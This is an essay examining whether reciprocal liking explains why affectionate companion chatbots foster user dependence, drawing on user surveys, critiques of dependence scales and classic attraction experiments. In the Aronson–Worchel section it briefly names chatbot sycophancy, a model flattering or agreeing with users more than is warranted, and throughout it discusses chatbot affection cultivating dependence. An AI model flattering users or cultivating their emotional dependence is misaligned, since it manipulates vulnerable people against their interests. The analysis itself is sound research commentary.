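# Does reciprocal liking explain why companion chatbots that express affection foster user dependence?

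## What companion chatbots say and what counts as dependence

Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They include purpose-built apps, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them that way. These systems often tell users that they value, miss or love them, and some users come to depend on them. One possible explanation is reciprocal liking, the tendency to like someone more after learning that they like you. Psychologists often illustrate it with a 1966 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Philip Worchel.

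In an invented but typical exchange, a woman tells a chatbot late in the evening that work went badly and nobody noticed. The chatbot replies that it noticed, that it looks forward to their talks, and that she matters to it. She writes back that it matters to her too, and she opens the app again before breakfast the next morning.

Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes Vera (a pseudonym), a 44-year-old from Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By the end of November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had declared their love for each other. The persona's self-description includes the words "possessive, protective, devoted". Vera told Tait she had not set out to create a companion.

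The proposed explanation is a chain with four links:

1. The chatbot expresses regard: it produces a statement that it likes, values or loves the user, whether or not a feeling lies behind the words.
2. The user takes the statement as regard.
3. The user likes the chatbot in return.
4. The liking turns into dependence.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A user can dismiss "you matter to me" as a stock phrase. She can believe it and find it cloying, or enjoy the chatbot for months and not much mind when the service closes. She can also depend on an affectionate chatbot for reasons unrelated to its affection, such as its availability at three in the morning.

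Some users believe that a chatbot's affectionate words express real liking. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 52 people who used conversational AI for more than practical tasks. Of these, 35 described the AI as a romantic partner and 17 as a friend. Some interviewees believed that the AI genuinely liked and understood them, although 14 of the 52 also acknowledged that they were dealing with a data-driven program. The researchers recruited people who already had an emotional connection to an AI, so we cannot infer from the interviews how often ordinary users come to believe this.

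### How many people use chatbots this way

Purpose-built apps are the visible part of the companion chatbot market. According to Scientific American, users can usually customise some aspects of a companion for free or pick a ready-made personality, and some pay for extras, typically 10 to 20 US dollars a month. Chen and colleagues cite 220 million downloads of such apps by July 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since many people install an app and then stop using it.

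*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide. It reports a survey of a census-representative sample of 2,026 UK adults, taken before they began a month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI at least once for company, social contact or emotional support. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this happened on general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which 68% used for these interactions. Only 5% had used a system designed for companionship.

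The 33% figure includes people who once asked ChatGPT how to get over a breakup as well as people like Vera. The daily figure, 4% of adults, is probably closer to the group in which dependence could develop, and that is still a lot of people. Kirk and colleagues also found that heavy users of AI in general were 15.5 times more likely to have sought companionship from it than people who had rarely or never used AI. That fits Vera's account of drifting into a relationship from everyday tasks, though a single survey can't show whether heavy use or companionship came first.

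### From liking to addiction

Writers on this subject use "attached", "dependent" and "addicted" loosely, and the fourth link of the chain means something different under each word.

Liking is how pleasant, engaging or likeable a user finds the chatbot. A commuter likes the chatbot if he enjoys trading jokes with its pirate character on the train, even if he has forgotten about it by the time he reaches the office.

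Attachment is a stronger claim. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes four functions of a stable bond in classic attachment theory. The person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feels distress on separation. A chatbot user who met all four might keep the conversation open through the day, go to it after a quarrel, take on a frightening job interview because it will be there afterwards, and grieve if it disappeared. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved after an update changed a companion's personality. Their grief is evidence of separation distress, but it doesn't establish whether the companion had ever served as a secure base.

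Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort or stability, with distress when it is unavailable. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a questionnaire study by Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), one young adult reported feeling obliged to talk to a chatbot to feel better whenever a big emotion such as anxiety came up. Emotional dependence overlaps with attachment, because both involve seeking comfort and disliking separation. But attachment also involves a secure base, which lets a person do more on their own, whereas someone who cannot calm down without a chatbot can do less.

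Dolan notes that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder. Use becomes problematic when the person loses control of it, neglects other priorities for it, or continues despite conflict and harm. A standard symptom is trying to cut back and failing. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study that included this symptom in its scale of problematic use and measured emotional attachment with a separate questionnaire.

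Addiction is a clinical category, and psychologists who want to keep the term meaningful reserve it for behaviour that involves both loss of control and serious damage to health or social functioning. Someone who repeatedly deletes a chatbot app, returns each time, and loses a job or a marriage over it would be an example. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes part of this pattern, reporting that deleting the apps had mixed results and that many users found willpower alone did not overcome the urge to go back.

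Real cases are hard to classify. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play function, users on Reddit expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but acknowledges that they may not be clinically diagnosable. An attachment researcher could interpret the same posts as separation distress. Some of the anger may also have come from customers who had lost a feature they liked.

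In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan describes in detail, Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues examined 12 original studies from a literature spanning 2010 to 2025. Ten were peer-reviewed and two were preprints. The reviewers compared what each study had measured with the strict definitions. They also treated physical robots, scripted chatbots and generative systems separately, reasoning that a robot in the room and a fluent text partner create different conditions for a bond.

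They concluded that people do form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies don't show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, mainly because researchers had put the same labels on very different experiences and had often grouped unlike technologies together. For example, one of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Those figures describe companionship and perhaps a safe haven. Calling the bond an attachment would also require evidence about exploration and separation, while calling it an addiction would require evidence of lost control and harm.

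The review's original search logs did not survive, so the team had to rebuild its list by checking each source again, and it describes the set as non-exhaustive. The review establishes that these 12 studies had not demonstrated attachment or addiction, which is much weaker than showing that neither exists. Other researchers are readier to use the word "attachment". Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents attachment as a clear framework for how chatbots create deep emotional bonds. Part of the disagreement seems to be about whether a bond must serve all four functions to count as attachment, or only some of them.

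Reciprocal liking could help explain why people rely on a chatbot for comfort and suffer without it, whether or not chatbot addiction is real. Chen and colleagues found such people. Of their 52 interviewees, 33 described negative reactions to the AI being unavailable or losing its memory, and 25 described the loss of their shared history as deep grief or a traumatic separation.

### What the scales measure

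Most research on the subject relies on questionnaires, and these also use terms inconsistently. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use, almost all of them surveys and more than half with college or university students. Several of the studies treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while another described dependence as generally the milder condition. One study intended to measure "reliance" measured emotional bonding instead, and another, presented as a study of problematic AI use, was about plagiarism and cheating.

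Dagnino and colleagues sort the studies into three groups: addiction or compulsive use, handing over one's thinking to AI, and emotional dependence. A single questionnaire can easily cover more than one. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers often adapt questionnaire items from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, or write new ones around symptoms such as craving and withdrawal. These items may not distinguish a person who needs the chatbot for comfort from one who needs it to finish an essay. Other scales measure a strong bond but include no indicator of dependence.

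Milton and colleagues asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly to respond to items from several of these scales. They also asked them directly whether they felt dependent, and 74 said they did. The table gives the median answers of those 74 and the other 216 to seven of the items, where 1 is the strongest disagreement.

| Item | Type of scale | Range | Felt dependent | Others |
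|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | Emotional dependence | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | Emotional dependence | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| "I would like to make friends with AI chatbots" | Emotional dependence | 1–5 | 2 | 1 |
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | Problematic use | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | Dependence and addiction | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
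| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | Dependence and addiction | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" | Dependence and addiction | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these items don't fit their headings well. Wanting to make friends with a chatbot is closer to liking than to dependence, and a person can be fully absorbed in a good novel without depending on it. This is a serious flaw when testing whether liking leads to dependence, because scores on a scale that counts liking as part of dependence will correlate with liking even if liking doesn't lead to dependence.

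More surprisingly, people who had just described themselves as dependent scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence measure overall. Their own accounts partly explain the low scores. They wrote about using AI constantly and for everything, saving time, and handing over their learning, their decisions and sometimes the task of calming themselves down. They also described losing skills and confidence. Feeling dependent was related to how often they turned to a chatbot, but session length was not a useful sign of dependence.

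Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss what dependence is like for the people who experience it, and they call for new measures that start from users' accounts. Part of the explanation is simpler. People can also call themselves dependent on a practical tool, such as a spreadsheet, and only five of the 74 students mentioned companionship-related reasons for using chatbots, such as talking to favourite characters. Their low scores on the emotional items may therefore be correct. However, the typical answer was also on the low side for "I rely too much on AI chatbots", which covers reliance of any kind. The words "too much" may explain this, because a student can feel dependent on something without thinking the dependence excessive, and some of these students reported better grades.

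Frequency of use can't replace a good scale either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people who use a chatbot a similar amount can be using it for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance, or as a central way to manage their emotions.

The inventory that Chen and colleagues built from their interviews and validated with 673 Chinese users comes closer to what the chain requires. Its 20 items do not assume that a bond is good or bad for the user. It scores separation anxiety separately from romantic intimacy, emotional investment and what the researchers call emotional realism, the sense that the AI is caring and sincere even when the user knows it is artificial. A researcher can therefore distinguish a user who feels that a chatbot loves her from one who cannot do without it. Testing whether feeling loved leads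 to dependence would require measuring the same people repeatedly or running an experiment.

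## The 1966 experiment by Aronson and Worchel

Psychologists cite Aronson and Worchel's experiment for reciprocal liking, but it began as part of an argument about why people like others who share their opinions. Being liked was one possible explanation, and Aronson and Worchel designed the experiment to test it against a rival one.

### The argument about similarity

The rival explanation came from the psychologist Donn Byrne, who had a simple, widely copied method for studying attraction, meaning how much one person likes another. A student filled in a survey of opinions on matters such as politics, birth control and gardening. About a week later, the student received a survey that a stranger had supposedly completed. The experimenters had forged it so that the stranger agreed with the student on a chosen share of the items. The student then rated how much they expected to like the stranger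 and enjoy working with them, each on a seven-point scale. The experimenters added the two ratings to get an attraction score between 2 and 14.

The scores rose with agreement in something close to a straight line. Ah Yun, in *The Effect of Attitude Similarity On Interpersonal Attraction*, a meta-analysis of 80 studies, gives the formula that Byrne and a colleague proposed in 1965:

attraction = 5.44 × (proportion of shared attitudes) + 6.62

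By this formula, a stranger who agrees about everything scores about 12.1 and a stranger who agrees about nothing scores 6.6. In *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, Byrne and Clore (1966) tested whether the formula held when strangers appeared in a colour film, on a tape recording or only as answers on a printed survey.

Byrne thought that agreement was rewarding in itself. People want to understand the world correctly, and someone who shares their view gives them some evidence that they do. Psychologists call this consensual validation. People then associate the pleasant feeling with the person who agreed with them.

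In 1965 Byrne and Rhamey added a second variable, the stranger's opinion of the student. *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity-Attraction Relationship* (Condon, 1977) describes the design. The stranger agreed with the student on all, two thirds, one third or none of the items. Some students also saw a favourable evaluation of themselves, others saw an unfavourable one, and a control group saw none. Agreement and evaluation both affected attraction, and Byrne and Rhamey calculated that evaluations should be given three times the weight of agreement on impersonal topics. They could fit this into Byrne's theory by treating the student's own merits as another topic on which two people can agree, and one that matters much more than an impersonal topic such as gardening.

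Aronson and Worchel interpreted the link between similarity and attraction differently. They suggested that it arises at least partly because people assume that those who share their attitudes will like them. If so, agreement matters mainly as a clue to being liked, and people who already know what someone thinks of them should care much less about it. The researchers expected this to be clearest when two people met face to face, and predicted that agreement would then have no effect.

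### What happened to the forty students

Each of 40 male students met a confederate, who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. The confederate either agreed or disagreed with the student on five of seven attitude items. The experimenters then asked both for written impressions, and only afterwards announced that the two would exchange them. The confederate's note called the student either "profound and interesting" or "shallow and uninteresting". Finally, the student rated the confederate.

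These were the average attraction scores:

| | Favourable note | Unfavourable note |
|---|---|---|
| Confederate agreed on five of seven items | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Confederate disagreed on five of seven items | 12.1 | 8.1 |

Averaging each column shows the effect of the note. Men with a favourable note gave the confederate 12.5, and men with an unfavourable one gave him 8.8. The difference of 3.7 points is nearly a third of the scale's range. Averaging each row gives 11.2 for the confederate who mostly agreed and 10.1 for the one who mostly disagreed, a difference of 1.1.

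Only the note had a statistically significant effect. Aronson and Worchel had predicted this result, and it is why the experiment became an illustration of reciprocal liking.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that similarity doesn't matter. With 40 participants, or ten per cell on average, it could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. The agreeing confederate was also rated higher after both kinds of note, by 0.8 points when the note was favourable and by 1.4 when it was not. And the experiment varied the notes more than it varied agreement. The notes ranged from a strong compliment to an insult, while the confederate agreed on either five items or two. Byrne's formula predicts a difference of just 2.3 points for that change in agreement, compared with 5.4 for the change from no agreement to complete agreement.

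### Byrne's reply

Byrne and Griffitt (1966), in *Similarity versus liking*, made the same objection within a year. They repeated the face-to-face experiment with a wider range of agreement and found that evaluations and similarity each affected attraction. The weights Byrne had derived from strangers known only on paper also fitted people who had met. Condon adds that Byrne and Griffitt reanalysed Aronson and Worchel's data and showed that they too were compatible with the earlier findings.

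A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the effect of agreement is linear, the 1.1 points that Aronson and Worchel found for a difference of three items would become about 2.6 points for a difference of all seven. That is still less than the effect of the note, but too large to ignore.

Later research partly supports both sides. Ah Yun found that similarity tended to have a bigger effect in studies with a bigger gap in agreement between the similar and dissimilar conditions, which supports Byrne and Griffitt. But meeting in person weakened the effect. It disappeared in conversations of about five minutes and returned in longer ones of up to half an hour. Ah Yun had expected something like this, because strangers tend to smile, choose safe topics and play down their differences when they first meet. Aronson and Worchel may therefore have been right that agreement matters little in a short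 meeting, though ordinary politeness could be the reason.

Similarity does generally go with attraction. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 313 laboratory and field investigations and found a correlation of 0.47, which is large for the field. Being liked still seems to matter more when the two are compared on equal terms. In a later experiment by Singh, thirty participants read about four invented strangers who agreed with them about everything or nothing and had judged them favourably or unfavourably. The judgements influenced attraction more than agreement did, even though agreement varied as much as possible.

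Condon tested Aronson and Worchel's idea that agreement is a clue to being liked, using 226 students and forged surveys. Students who saw a stranger disagree with them on every item expected the stranger to like them at 8.1 on the 2-to-14 scale, and this rose steadily to 11.7 for a stranger who agreed on every item. Condon then looked at the 115 students who had received no evaluation and so had to guess how much the stranger liked them. Among these students, the correlation between expecting to be liked and liking the stranger was 0.65 with perceived agreement held constant. The correlation between perceived agreement and liking was only 0.19 with the expectation held constant, so agreement had little connection with liking apart from the expectation that came with it.

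However, these are correlations between answers that students gave within minutes of each other, so the influence could run the other way. A student may assume that a stranger would like him because he already likes the stranger. Singh, Yeo and colleagues, in *Multiple mediators of the attitude similarity-attraction relationship*, also found that expecting to be liked accounted for more of the effect of similarity on attraction than people's assessment of the stranger's qualities did, but they too relied on ratings from the same sitting.

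A better test, which Aronson and Worchel had tried to run, is to tell people outright whether they are liked and see whether agreement still matters. Singh, Goh and colleagues (2015) ran this test in *The Similarity and Liking Effects on Interpersonal Attraction* with 176 students, most of them women, at a university in Southeast Asia. Similarity still affected attraction when the students knew how their partner felt about them, although the partner's liking had a much stronger effect. Similarity therefore seems to attract people partly because it is a clue that they will be liked, but Byrne's camp was right that this is not the only reason.

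If agreement makes people expect to be liked, a chatbot that endorses everything a user says may seem fond of her even if it never expresses affection. Praise can also make people perceive more agreement. Condon's students thought that a stranger who had praised them agreed with them more (3.9 on a seven-point scale, against 3.5 without praise), although the real amount of agreement was the same. Condon concluded that the famous three-to-one weighting was a statistical artefact, because it treats agreement and being liked as separate when people don't keep them separate. A study of chatbot users that measures only affectionate language could similarly attribute to affection some of the effect of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted.

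### What the experiment cannot show about chatbots

Aronson and Worchel had no group that received a neutral note or no note at all, so the 3.7-point difference could be mostly a gain from praise, mostly a loss from insult, or an even mixture. They didn't need a neutral group to compare the effects of evaluation and similarity. But companion chatbots rarely insult their users, so the relevant comparison for them is between affection and ordinary civility. The best-known demonstration of reciprocal liking therefore doesn't measure how much a compliment makes people warm to someone.

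The middle of the scale, 8, is a poor substitute for the missing group, because people don't start at the midpoint with a stranger. Using it would make almost the whole effect look like a gain from praise, since even the insulted men gave an average of 8.8. In Condon's experiment, students who received no evaluation gave the stranger 9.4 on average, although he or she agreed with them only about half the time across the group. Students who received a glowing evaluation gave 10.7, a gain of 1.3 points, which is roughly a third of the 3.7-point gap that Aronson and Worchel found between praise and insult. The two experiments are too different for us to subtract one result from the other, since Condon's students never met the stranger. Condon also left out unfavourable evaluations, because he thought it wrong to tell undergraduates that a fellow student found them immoral and unintelligent,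 so his results don't show how much an insult reduces liking. Still, they are a reason not to apply the full 3.7-point gap to a chatbot that is only ever pleasant.

Singh, Goh and colleagues tested the effects of being liked and being disliked in one experiment. They gave some students a forged questionnaire in which a future partner was very keen to meet them, gave others one in which the partner was not keen at all, and told a control group nothing about the partner's feelings. Compared with the control group, students were more attracted to a keen partner and less attracted to one who was not keen. So being liked does increase attraction, at least between people who expect to meet. The keen partner's answers are also closer than Aronson and Worchel's note to what a companion chatbot says. "Profound and interesting" is partly a judgment of a man's intellect, and someone can think a colleague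 profound without wanting to spend an evening with him. For chatbots, the relevant comparison is between praise and neutral feedback from a machine, and researchers have since made that comparison with computers.

Similarity research has had a version of the same problem. Ah Yun describes the "repulsion hypothesis", which holds that disagreement drives people away but similarity does not increase liking, because people take agreement for granted. Testing this requires a group that knows nothing about the stranger's attitudes, which few studies had included.

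The experiment also can't show whether repetition would strengthen or weaken the effect. Each of the 40 men had one meeting and read one note, whereas someone like Vera, with her customised Claude, may read affectionate messages every day for months. They could affect her more over time, or she could start to skim past phrases like "you matter to me". In the similarity studies, the effect of similarity changed between five and thirty minutes of conversation, so we shouldn't assume that first reactions last.

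The experiment also measured attraction with only two ratings. They are reasonable measures of liking, the third link of the chain, but Aronson and Worchel did not record whether a participant looked for the other man again, turned to him when upset or missed him. Those responses would bear on the fourth link, from liking to dependence, and a participant could have given the highest possible ratings without showing any of them.

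A later study, *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971), measured behaviour. Sixty female undergraduates received requests from a person whom the experimenter had made likeable or unlikeable. More of them complied with the likeable person, but only when the request was relatively large. Liking can therefore change what people do as well as what they write on a form. But doing someone a favour once doesn't show that you depend on them. The experimenter also created liking by combining shared attitudes with favourable ratings of the participant, so we can't tell how much of the compliance came from being liked.

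Finally, the note looked sincere because the experimenters asked for the notes before announcing the exchange. A participant had good reason to think that the other man had written his honest opinion, with nothing to gain from flattery. He could therefore take the words as regard, which is the second link of the chain, and Aronson and Worchel could study what follows. Users of a companion chatbot don't have this reason to believe its affection, because it is addressed to them from the start and they sometimes pay for it.

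Condon's results suggest that mild suspicion does not necessarily prevent reciprocal liking. His students rated a stranger who had praised them as less sincere than one who had offered no opinion (5.2 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale) and found the information about that stranger less believable, but they still liked the stranger more. However, they believed the stranger was a fellow student, who could have meant the praise.

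## Why people like those who like them

The men in Aronson and Worchel's experiment came to like a stranger who had praised them, but the experiment was not designed to find out why praise has this effect. The reason matters a great deal for chatbots. If people like an admirer because compliments are pleasant, a chatbot's compliments might work as well as a person's. But if they like an admirer because they expect him to treat them well, a user who believes that a chatbot has no feelings or intentions has no such reason to like it.

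### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that being liked is rewarding. A compliment is pleasant and lifts self-esteem, and people come to like whoever makes them feel this way. Byrne explained similarly why people like those who agree with them. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, a set of experiments on bosses and flattery, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) add that most people already think well of themselves, so a compliment fits what they believe, and they often fail to examine the giver's motives.

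Another explanation is that people assume those who like them mean well and will treat them well, as Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert (2010) note in *He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not*. This inferred goodwill is known as benevolent intent. A new employee who hears that a colleague likes her can expect his help when she makes a mistake, so she may like him before he has done anything for her.

The remaining explanation is that people value being singled out. Praise from a teacher who praises two essays a year is better evidence of a good essay than praise from one who praises everything. Affection may work similarly. If someone likes you and few other people, you can conclude that you are special to them.

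Rogers and colleagues also mention that people feel indebted for a compliment and repay it with favours. This helps explain why flattered managers hand out promotions, but a sense of debt explains favours better than it explains liking.

These explanations are compatible. A compliment from a friend usually gives the recipient pleasure, a reason to expect goodwill and a sense of being special. To tell which of these effects matters, researchers need cases in which one is missing.

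### Montoya and Insko on benevolent intent

In *Toward a more complete understanding of the reciprocity of liking effect*, Montoya and Insko (2008) ran two studies to test the role of benevolent intent. They started from interdependence theory, which explains two people's behavior by how each one's outcomes depend on what the other does. In this theory, knowing that someone likes you is useful because it helps you predict what they will do when your interests are at stake.

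In Study 1, with 52 participants, an admirer's expressed attraction led people to infer that the admirer meant well towards them. This inference statistically accounted for, or mediated, the link between the admirer's liking and both the affective and behavioural attraction people felt in return. Affective attraction is warm feeling, and behavioural attraction is roughly a readiness to act on it, for example by spending time with the person.

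The sample was small, and, as with Condon's correlations, liking could cause the belief in good intentions instead of resulting from it. Kenny (2021), a psychologist who studies how people perceive each other, describes a closely related tendency called assumed reciprocity, in which people who like someone tend to think that the person likes them back. He calls it one of the strongest effects in the field. Likewise, a chatbot user could believe that the chatbot cares about her because she is fond of it.

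In Study 2, which had 173 participants, an admirer's stated intentions sometimes did not fit the attraction they expressed. For example, a classmate might tell you that you are wonderful, then say she would rather do the group project with someone else. Participants returned the warm feeling in all cases, but they did not return behavioural attraction when the stated intentions were inconsistent with the liking.

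This complicates the result of Study 1. If people felt warmly towards admirers only because they expected good treatment, participants should have felt no warmth towards an admirer whose plans contradicted that expectation. The pleasure of being liked may have been enough to make them feel warmly anyway. They may also have still believed that the admirer meant them some good, since a person can like you and still have reasons to work with someone else. Either way, people seem to need less evidence of good intentions to feel warmly towards an admirer than to act on that feeling.

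Study 2 suggests that the third link in the chain from chatbot affection to dependence, liking, could hold while the fourth fails. A user might like a chatbot that says it loves her and still not change her routine to spend time with it. If Montoya and Insko are right, her behaviour will depend partly on whether the chatbot's conduct matches its words. Companion chatbots have an advantage over many human admirers here, because a chatbot that promises to be available whenever she needs it usually is, even at three in the morning. But if it says it is devoted to her and then forgets what she told it last week, its conduct contradicts its words, as with the classmate who prefers another partner.

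### When the admirer wants something

Ingratiation means expressing regard for someone to gain something from them. Since Edward Jones's 1964 book *Ingratiation*, psychologists have studied it mostly in everyday settings such as offices, where an employee might praise a manager's judgement shortly before asking for a day off. It helps test whether people like those who compliment them because they infer good intentions or because compliments are pleasant, since a selfish motive should make good intentions seem less likely without making the compliment less pleasant.

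Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation, such as flattering a manager, had a small positive effect on evaluations of the flatterer's performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. As in Montoya and Insko's Study 2, it seems easier to win someone's good feelings than a response with practical consequences. The effects also varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging the flatterer had received the flattery or only watched.

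Flattery affects recipients and onlookers very differently. Research that Rogers and colleagues review, including experiments by the psychologist Roos Vonk, indicates that recipients judge flatterers favourably because they want to believe the praise. Onlookers, who do not get the pleasure of being praised, are quicker to suspect a motive. In their own experiments, with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively believed the flattery, and thought the leader less competent.

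The gap between recipients and onlookers supports the reward explanation, since both hear the same words and can see the same motive, but only the recipient enjoys the compliment. It isn't decisive, because a recipient may know that she prepared the presentation well, and so have better grounds than an onlooker for thinking the praise sincere.

Onlookers can misjudge how affectionate chatbots influence their users. Someone may read in a magazine that Vera's customised Claude describes itself as "possessive, protective, devoted" and feel nothing, but that reaction is little evidence of how the words affect Vera.

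A stronger test uses flattery that the recipients recognise as insincere. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta ran such experiments at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010). Participants read a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense, though nobody at the store had ever seen them and the store obviously wanted to sell them clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive.

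Chan and Sengupta wanted to separate people's considered opinion of the store (the explicit attitude) from their automatic reaction (the implicit attitude). In one experiment, some participants had five seconds to answer each question, while others had no time limit. Those with the limit rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. Chan and Sengupta interpret this to mean that the flattery pleased everyone, and that people with time to think then corrected for it.

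In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a second store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% picked the flattering store, which is close to chance. Of those who chose three days later, 80% picked it. The researchers think that by then people's considered objection to the flattery had faded while the good feeling remained.

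Another of the experiments makes it less likely that flattery worked only because people remembered the flattering leaflet better. Before seeing the leaflet, some participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and others about something in their personality that they wanted to change. Flattery had less effect on the implicit attitudes of those who had just affirmed themselves and more on those of participants who had just criticised themselves. The exercises changed how much participants needed a compliment, without giving them any information about the store's intentions. The self-esteem version of the reward explanation would predict this pattern.

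The implicit attitudes were also durable. Learning that the store had high prices and a limited range of clothes lowered participants' considered opinion of it but not their automatic reaction to it.

In the research on people, this leaflet is probably the closest thing to a chatbot that praises every user, because it flattered anyone who picked it up and had an obvious commercial purpose. The woman in the invented exchange at the start, whose work went badly and went unnoticed, resembles the participants who had just written about their faults, so she may be especially receptive to kind words from a chatbot.

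However, the experiments were small, with 55 students in one of them, as HKUST reports. Preferring a store's coupon is also very different from being fond of someone. And the leaflet praised readers' taste, so they could believe the compliment without trusting the store. When a chatbot says "I value you", it makes a claim about its own feelings. A user who thinks it has no feelings is left with no flattering fact about herself to believe, although the words may still be pleasant to read.

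### Affection for everyone

Speed dating is a good way to study whether people care about being singled out, because each person meets many others in quick succession. Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2007), in *Selective Versus Unselective Romantic Desire*, ran seven sessions for 156 undergraduates. Each student had four-minute dates with 9 to 13 people of the opposite sex. After every date, students rated how much they liked the other person, how sexually attracted they were, and how likely they were to say yes to another meeting.

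The researchers analysed the ratings with Kenny's social relations model, which separates how much a person likes others in general from how much they like someone in particular. Ordinary averages mix the two. Suppose Anna gives Ben an 8 out of 9. If she gives most men about 8, the rating mainly reflects her general enthusiasm. If she gives most men a 4, it reflects something particular about Ben. The model calculates whether people who like most others are liked by most others, and whether people who especially like one person are especially liked by that person in return.

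Students tended to return desire only when it was directed at them in particular. When a student was especially drawn to one partner, that partner tended to be especially drawn to the student, with a correlation of 0.14. Students who desired everyone tended to be less desired, with a correlation of −0.41. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers corrected the second for measurement error, as is usual for this type of correlation. People also reported less chemistry with dates who desired everyone. The yes-or-no decisions of another 608 people, with an average age of 40, at commercial speed-dating events supported similar conclusions.

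Eastwick and colleagues suspected that people can tell when a date is unselective. They had asked students to guess what percentage of the other people in the room each date would say yes to. Students guessed higher for dates who did desire more people, and they felt less desire for dates they thought were unselective. These perceptions partly accounted for the negative correlation, though the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

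Kenny's alternative explanation is that attractive people are liked more and tend to like others less, which would produce a negative correlation even if nobody noticed or cared how selective a date was. Eastwick and colleagues had considered this and controlled for coders' ratings of the students' physical attractiveness, and the negative correlation remained. That answers the objection for looks, but the ratings do not capture charm or confidence, which could have the same effect.

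A 1973 experiment by Elaine Walster and her colleagues varied selectivity directly. As Whitchurch and colleagues describe it, men were most attracted to a potential date who was keen on them but not on other men, and less attracted to a woman who was keen on several men or unenthusiastic about dating anyone. This is better evidence that selectivity itself matters, at least in romance.

Outside romance, being friendly to everyone does not seem to make a person less liked. Sears (1983) cites earlier work in which observers generally liked people who gave favourable evaluations more than people who gave negative ones. *Do Agency and Communion Explain the Relationship Between Perceiver and Target Effects* (Schauf, Dufner and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 64 studies with 17,561 participants, found that people who see others as warm and friendly tend to be seen that way themselves, with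 a correlation of up to 0.18. It covers judgements of personality but excludes ratings of liking, so it is only indirect evidence about reciprocal liking. It also excludes dating studies, partly because of Eastwick and colleagues' results.

This difference makes sense because a friend can have many other friends without your friendship losing much, whereas romantic love usually implies choosing one person over others. A chatbot that tells all its users it enjoys talking to them resembles a sociable colleague, but if it tells them all that it loves them, it resembles the speed dater who says yes to everyone. If users respond to machines as they do to people, knowing about the other users should reduce the appeal of a chatbot's declarations of love more than that of its friendliness.

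But users may not think about the other users. The speed daters could tell from a person's behaviour how eager they were, and knew that the same person would be sitting opposite someone else four minutes later. A chatbot user sees only her own conversation, in which the chatbot mentions her job and her sister's wedding. She may know that the same system is talking affectionately to many other people and still see nothing that reminds her of it. Customisation can weaken the objection further. Vera could reasonably say that the persona she shaped with Claude talks to nobody else, even though the underlying model does.

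### Changes in affection and uncertainty about it

A chatbot can express affection from the first message and keep it at the same level for months. Two lines of research suggest that there are more effective ways to be liked.

In 1965, Aronson and Darwyn Linder proposed that people respond to changes in another person's regard for them. According to the reference entry *gain-loss theory of interpersonal attraction*, increases and decreases in someone's rewarding behaviour affect us more than a constant level does. We most like people who are cool at first and become warm, and least like those who are warm at first and become cool. A new boss who starts praising you after three difficult months could therefore mean more to you than one who has praised you since your first day.

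By this reasoning, a chatbot that is devoted from the start misses the extra liking that growing affection would bring, and it risks being liked less if its affection later declines. An update that makes an affectionate companion more reserved should bother users more than if it had been equally reserved from the beginning. Boles describes grief after an update changed a companion's personality, which is consistent with this prediction, but simpler explanations, such as missing a familiar character, could also explain the grief.

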